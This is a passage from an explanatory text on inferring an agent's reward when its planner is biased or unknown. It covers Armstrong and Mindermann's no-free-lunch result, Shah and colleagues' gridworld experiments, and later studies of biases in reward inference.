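Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and would produce 4.2% or more in fewer than one case in a hundred.

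This is good evidence that one score per model does not fully explain the votes, though the misfit is small and gets weaker if ties count as half a win for each side. It is not good evidence for limited attention, because models have different strengths, and pooling votes across many people and questions can create loops even if every rater pays full attention and has consistent preferences. A result without loops would not have shown that the scores measure what people really value. If raters systematically favor a familiar format, the models that use it get higher scores and no loops appear.

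Measurements other than the choice can help separate attention from reward. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known. The same difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times contained some. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

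Slow answers could thus help distinguish options that are nearly equal from those whose difference is hard to see. But response times also depend on how hard the judgment is, and people judging chatbot answers may behave differently from people judging angles. Inferring a reward from response times would require an assumption about how response times relate to the reward. Researchers could check that relation in the bar experiment only because they knew the right answers.

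### A prior that favors competent planners

A forum commenter proposed a prior over planners to get around the no-free-lunch result. The prior gives more weight to planners that earn a higher average reward over randomly chosen reward functions. The commenter reasoned that planners that are good at earning rewards are more likely to exist.

The prior penalizes the worst degenerate planners. Suppose R and −R are equally likely. A negated planner's score under R is minus the original planner's score under −R, so its average score is minus the original's. An indifferent planner loses under −R whatever it gains under R, so its average score is zero.

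The student's small task, with only Early and Drafted, gives some actual scores. Suppose the hand-in reward, the drafting reward and their negatives are equally likely, and that planners rest when two actions tie:

| Planner | Hand-in | Drafting | Negated hand-in | Negated drafting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Tired | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
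| Negated tired | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Negated rational | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.75 |

The rational planner always has the highest score, because no planner can earn more than the maximum under any reward. It also fits every policy when paired with R_π. So the planner with the most prior weight can explain any behavior without any mistakes.

The effect on the reward is easy to calculate if a planner's weight is exp(k × score), the kind of rule the commenter suggested. Each of the four rewards contributes a quarter of the score, so the exponential splits into one factor per reward. If all 256 possible planners are allowed, this gives

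P(π | R) ∝ exp(k × (value of π under R) / 4).

The prior is therefore equivalent to assuming that the student is Boltzmann-rational in choosing between whole policies. This assumption copes as badly with habits here as it did before. If the four rewards start out equally likely, an observer who sees that she writes and then rests will reach these probabilities:

| Reward | Her regret | k = 0 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
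|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-in | 1 | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Drafting | 0 | 25% | 54% | 70% |
| Negated hand-in | 0 | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| Negated drafting | 2 | 25% | 5% | 0.2% |

When k, the weight the prior gives to competence, is 0, the student's behavior reveals nothing about her reward. As k grows, the observer keeps only the rewards under which she made no mistake. If she wants to hand in her paper but is too tired to finish it, the prior misleads the observer by making it seem more likely that she wants the paper to stay unfinished.

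The commenter also suggested weighting the rewards by simplicity when averaging. If the observer uses the same weights to judge which reward is the true one, this counts against R_π, which is about as complex as the policy itself. But it also weakens the prior for any reward that takes many bits to describe, since that reward hardly affects the average. A planner could get almost the highest possible score by pursuing every simple reward perfectly, even if it did the opposite for one complicated reward, such as a real person's. Penalizing complicated planners as well would make such exceptions less likely, but the observer would still have to decide how many bits of complexity a given gain in competence justifies. Shah and colleagues use a related restriction in the simulations that start from a near-optimal planner, but not in those that supply some known rewards instead.

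### Reading Alice's program

Looking inside an agent can provide evidence that is missing from its actions. In the poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice wants either to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold beats her hand, so she has a 99.9% chance of winning based on the cards alone.

Suppose that someone judging by Bob's confident manner alone would give her a 20% chance. Her two possible programs then run as follows:

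| Step | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate her chance of winning | from the cards: 99.9% | from Bob's behavior: 20% |
| Rule | call if above 50% | call if below 50% |
| Action | call | call |

In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, yet both programs call, so only the code tells them apart.

Watching more hands would also distinguish the two programs. If Bob looked nervous while Alice held the same cards, she would still call under the money program but fold under the love program. But we can learn from her behavior which program she runs without learning what she wants. A player who always calls with strong cards may want to win, or she may want to lose and believe that strong cards lose. Armstrong and Mindermann note that when we judge someone's aims by how she acts in other situations, we already rely on many assumptions about people.

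The code doesn't rule out the strange belief either, because its labels need interpreting. The money program computes a number called P_win and calls if it is above one half. If we rename that number P_lose and change nothing else, the program runs identically but describes someone who wants to lose and is badly wrong about poker. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to the old problem of *symbol grounding*, which is how symbols inside a system come to mean anything.

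One way to interpret the number is to compare it with what happens. If it is high before hands that Alice wins and low before hands that she loses, it tracks her chance of winning. To conclude that she believes she will win, we must assume her beliefs are roughly accurate. To conclude that she wants to win, we must also assume her final step serves her goal, since she could want to lose and make the comparison backwards. Both are assumptions about her planner, but they are much weaker than assuming she is fully rational.

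Even with correct labels, there may be no reward to find. Neither program has a variable for money or love. Apart from the source of the estimate, the programs differ only in whether Alice calls when the estimate is above or below one half, so the direction of that inequality is the only part of the code that reflects what she wants.

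## Simulation experiments that learn the planner and the reward together

Researchers can write an agent that contains a variable for its reward, which neither of Alice's programs has. They choose the agent's reward and planner, show a learning program only the agent's behavior, and compare the reward the program infers with the one they chose. Shah and colleagues ran an early test like this in 2019. Their program had to learn the agents' planners as well as their rewards, which Theorem 1 makes impossible without further assumptions. The researchers tried assuming either that the agents are close to optimal or that the observer already knows some of their rewards.

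### Biased agents in a gridworld

Each task used a random 14-by-14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. At each step the agent could stay put or move in one of four directions, and it sometimes slipped sideways when it moved.

Shah and colleagues wrote six agents for these grids. One planned optimally. Two discounted hyperbolically, like the gym-goers described earlier. The naive one stopped at any small reward it passed on the way to a large one, and the sophisticated one took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation. A myopic agent considered only nearby rewards. An overconfident agent underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one made needless detours around penalties. Each agent also had a noisy version that chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities, for a total of 12 kinds. The learning program received 8,000 policies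 of each kind.

The program's model of the planner was a neural network that took a grid and a reward and returned a policy. Its structure imitates a standard method for computing optimal plans. Gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each improve the fit, can adjust the network while the rewards stay fixed, or the rewards while the network stays fixed, or both at once. Each of the two assumptions led to its own algorithm:

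- If the observer knows some rewards, the network first learns to turn 7,000 known rewards into the agent's policies. The program then keeps the network fixed and infers the rewards in the other 1,000 tasks.
- If the agent is near-optimal, the network first learns to imitate 7,000 simulated policies from an optimal agent. The program uses this network to make a first guess at the biased agent's rewards, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit all 8,000 policies.

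To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues computed the best plan for it and measured the true reward that plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

### Better predictions from a useless reward

Averaged over the 12 kinds of agent, joint training earned 86.4% of the possible reward with the near-optimal start and 2.6% without it. Both versions used the same kind of network and the same measure of fit.

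Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, left the rewards where they were, and tested how well each inferred planner and reward predicted what the agent would do next. For the optimal agent, they found:

| Method | Share of possible reward | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training from a near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Joint training without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimality | 98.1% | 25.7% |

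The version without the start predicted better for all 12 kinds of agent, so an observer who judged the two versions by their predictions would pick the useless reward every time. The several-environment version of the theorem implies that more behavior of the same sort would not correct the mistake.

The exact calculation found the best reward but made the worst predictions, with an accuracy of 25.7%, not much better than guessing among five actions. Shah and colleagues point out that several actions are often equally good, which makes the agent's choice hard to predict. A trained network can improve its predictions by learning how an agent breaks ties, but this reveals nothing about what the agent wants. Ties alone may not explain such low accuracy.

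The useless reward doesn't seem to belong to any of Armstrong and Mindermann's three degenerate pairs. An indifferent planner with memorized policies would have failed with the new walls, so the inferred reward probably contained some information about where the agent was heading, in a form that only that network could use. A negated reward would have sent the agent to the worst square it could find and scored far below zero. Every kind of agent had the same score of 2.6%, with the same margin of error. This suggests that the inferred rewards led to much the same plans regardless of the agent's behavior, but Shah and colleagues do not explain the identical scores.

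The algorithm uses the assumption of near-optimality only to set its starting point. Training then optimizes only for fit to the behavior, and it ends with a sensible reward because small adjustments tend to lead to a planner-reward pair close to the initial one. If the agents had been minimizing their rewards, the same starting point would have led the algorithm to the opposite of each true reward.

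### How much the program learned about biases

The averages for steady and noisy agents show where the gains came from. Every method in this table uses a network as the planner:

| Method | Six steady agents | Six noisy agents | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Learn both, from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
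| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |

Joint training did about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions for each agent, and never beat it by more than 2.5 percentage points. This is useful because an observer wouldn't know which assumption to choose. But the result is mainly evidence that the program learned how noisy the agents were, and only weak evidence that it learned their systematic biases.

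The evidence that the program learned a bias was clearer when the rewards were known. For the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, the program scored almost 99% with known rewards, while neither fixed assumption scored more than 77.3%. Joint training scored only 76% and 77% for these agents, its lowest scores.

Using a network instead of an exact planner itself reduced performance. For the optimal agent, the exact calculation earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards and 88.5% for joint training. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for joint training, but in its appendix that figure belongs to coordinate ascent, a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn.) Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

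The exact calculation averaged 96% on the steady agents, even though it wrongly treated five of the six as optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work this well because a biased agent may still eventually reach the best square. An observer who assumes the agent is optimal will then identify that square correctly, and going there and staying earns nearly all the available reward. The same calculation did much worse on the noisy agents, averaging 48% and earning less than 9% on each of two of them.

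### When a bias reveals more than rationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested whether an agent's biases always make its reward harder to learn. They gave the observer the agent's exact planner, so that only the reward was unknown. They expected rational agents to reveal the most about their rewards, but biased agents often revealed more.

In one simulation, a driver wants to merge into a lane between two other cars, and an observer must infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four weights, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if speed matters a lot. Watching the three-step planner gave the observer about as much information as cutting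 the four candidate weights to two.

Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality on 20 small random tasks with 64 possible rewards each. They produced each kind by altering one part of the standard calculation of an optimal plan. For example, they made an optimist by inflating the chances of good outcomes. With each kind set to its most informative strength, seven of the eight revealed more about the reward after 30 steps of behavior than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias that distorts the size of gains and losses. Since Chan and colleagues chose the strengths this way, the result doesn't mean that people's actual biases are helpful.

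A bias helps us infer the reward when it makes behavior depend more on the reward. The tired student's bias makes her behavior depend less on it on the last evening, when she rests regardless of what she wants. We could learn nothing about her reward from that evening's choice, even if we knew her planner perfectly.

The benefit also depends on knowing the planner. When the observer treated systematically biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, the rewards it inferred could be worse than its prior beliefs. For example, a short-sighted agent may take a small reward because it never notices a larger one farther away. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the two rewards are worth about the same.

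However, observers who knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong usually did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. These simulations measure the average effect of a small error in a few small environments, whereas Skalse and Abate's misspecification theorems show how bad the effect can be.

### What has improved since 2019

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reran the gridworld tests with a network that learns from examples to map a policy directly to a reward, without modeling the planner. Trained on 5,000 policies with known rewards, the network came close to the maximum score for every kind of agent and did at least as well as the 2019 algorithm on each. They think the older method lost accuracy because it had to learn an approximate planner and then work backward through it.

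They also tried the method on a simulated robot arm that gave deliberately misleading demonstrations, circling a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its goal. After training on 1,280 tasks with known rewards, the system inferred the goals well enough for a new robot to score 0.93, where 0 means no closer than at the start and 1 means at the goal. A robot trained on the true reward scored 0.96. Robots trained with three standard imitation methods, which take demonstrations at face value, ended up farther from the goal than they started.

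This is close to the case of the negated planner, which can never be detected from behavior alone. It can be detected when the rewards are known, because the system can then observe how the planner acts on a given reward. The method still assumes that later demonstrations come from the same kind of demonstrator. If the arm started moving directly to its goal, the system would infer a goal on the wrong side.

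Labels also have to cover the situations a robot might reach. When they did not, the inferred reward sometimes contained errors that the robot learned to exploit. On a harder task, in which the arm had to pick up and place an object, cutting the number of training tasks from 1,280 to 80 reduced the score from 0.78 to 0.50.

Other recent work infers the bias when the reward is known. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulated drivers who plan using only some of the objects on the road. The method recovered how strongly 1,000 such drivers tended to notice or ignore ice and traffic cones. It was less accurate for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers notice them whatever their bias.

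When Banerjee and colleagues instead modeled a driver who overlooked ice as receiving a bonus reward for driving on it, the best-fitting model was too erratic and sometimes missed the destination. A reward built from the driver's whole policy would have fit, but their reward had only a few adjustable numbers. They leave inferring the reward and the attention bias together to future work.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines demonstrations with a second source of evidence. A robot learns to carry a cup of coffee from a teacher who may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a person. The robot can detect that the cup's distance from the person varies a lot between demonstrations. An earlier system, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), provides a comparison by simulating teachers who attend to every possible combination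 of features.

Variation alone doesn't show whether the teacher was careless about the person or didn't mind the cup being close. Merker and colleagues settle this by using a language model to identify which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot then asks the teacher to choose between two movements that differ in the neglected feature, and tells them what to look for. In simulation, starting from this diagnosis improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. But the decision to treat the cup's distance from the person as neglected comes from what the language model has learned about what people usually care about, so it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong hoped to keep short.

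Changing what happens to a person can also reveal some biases. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either win or lose. Suppose one option wins 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its losses for wins. The user then perceives a win 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time, and acts exactly like an unbiased user whose option really wins 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices and doesn't know the true odds can't tell the two users apart.

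The observer can do better if the bias makes users ignore losses only from an option they already trust. Biechy and colleagues prove that forcing this option to lose many times in a row will distinguish biased users from unbiased ones, because an unbiased user will abandon it and a biased one will probably keep choosing it. The test can fail for biases that do not depend on the user's beliefs. It also identifies the bias by assuming that the user wants to win.

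### Real people have no stipulated reward

The gridworld scores have a clear meaning because Shah and colleagues wrote each agent's reward themselves. If they had written the negated pair instead, the correct answer would have been the opposite reward. A high score therefore shows that a method can recover the pair the researchers chose when the behavior comes from planners like theirs. It cannot show that people have rewards of this form or that their biases resemble the simulated ones.

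Chan and colleagues say they did not test people because people show many biases at once, some of them still undiscovered, and because nobody has access to a person's true reward. Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem, because their answers are also behavior that biases can affect, and researchers who misjudge that effect would never find out.

Experiments with people therefore usually need another measure of success. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a driving game. They inferred a reward together with several policies that pursue it over different numbers of steps, then fitted a rule for how much weight to give each policy in each situation. Their method correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the first game and 71.8%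 in the second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes people plan over the whole task.

These results are good evidence that the model describes how people play, but much weaker evidence that it has found what the players want, since the gridworld program also predicted better even when the reward it learned was useless. Kim and colleagues rule out the worst alternatives, such as the negated planner, by considering only planners that pursue the reward. The games did award points, for instance for crossing quickly without being hit, but a player who waits for a large gap in the traffic may value safety more than the points reflect, or may just not be looking far ahead.

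Kim and colleagues found that measures based on the inferred planning depth correlated with players' self-reported anxiety and impulsiveness. This gives some outside evidence about the planner, but they have no comparable check on the reward.
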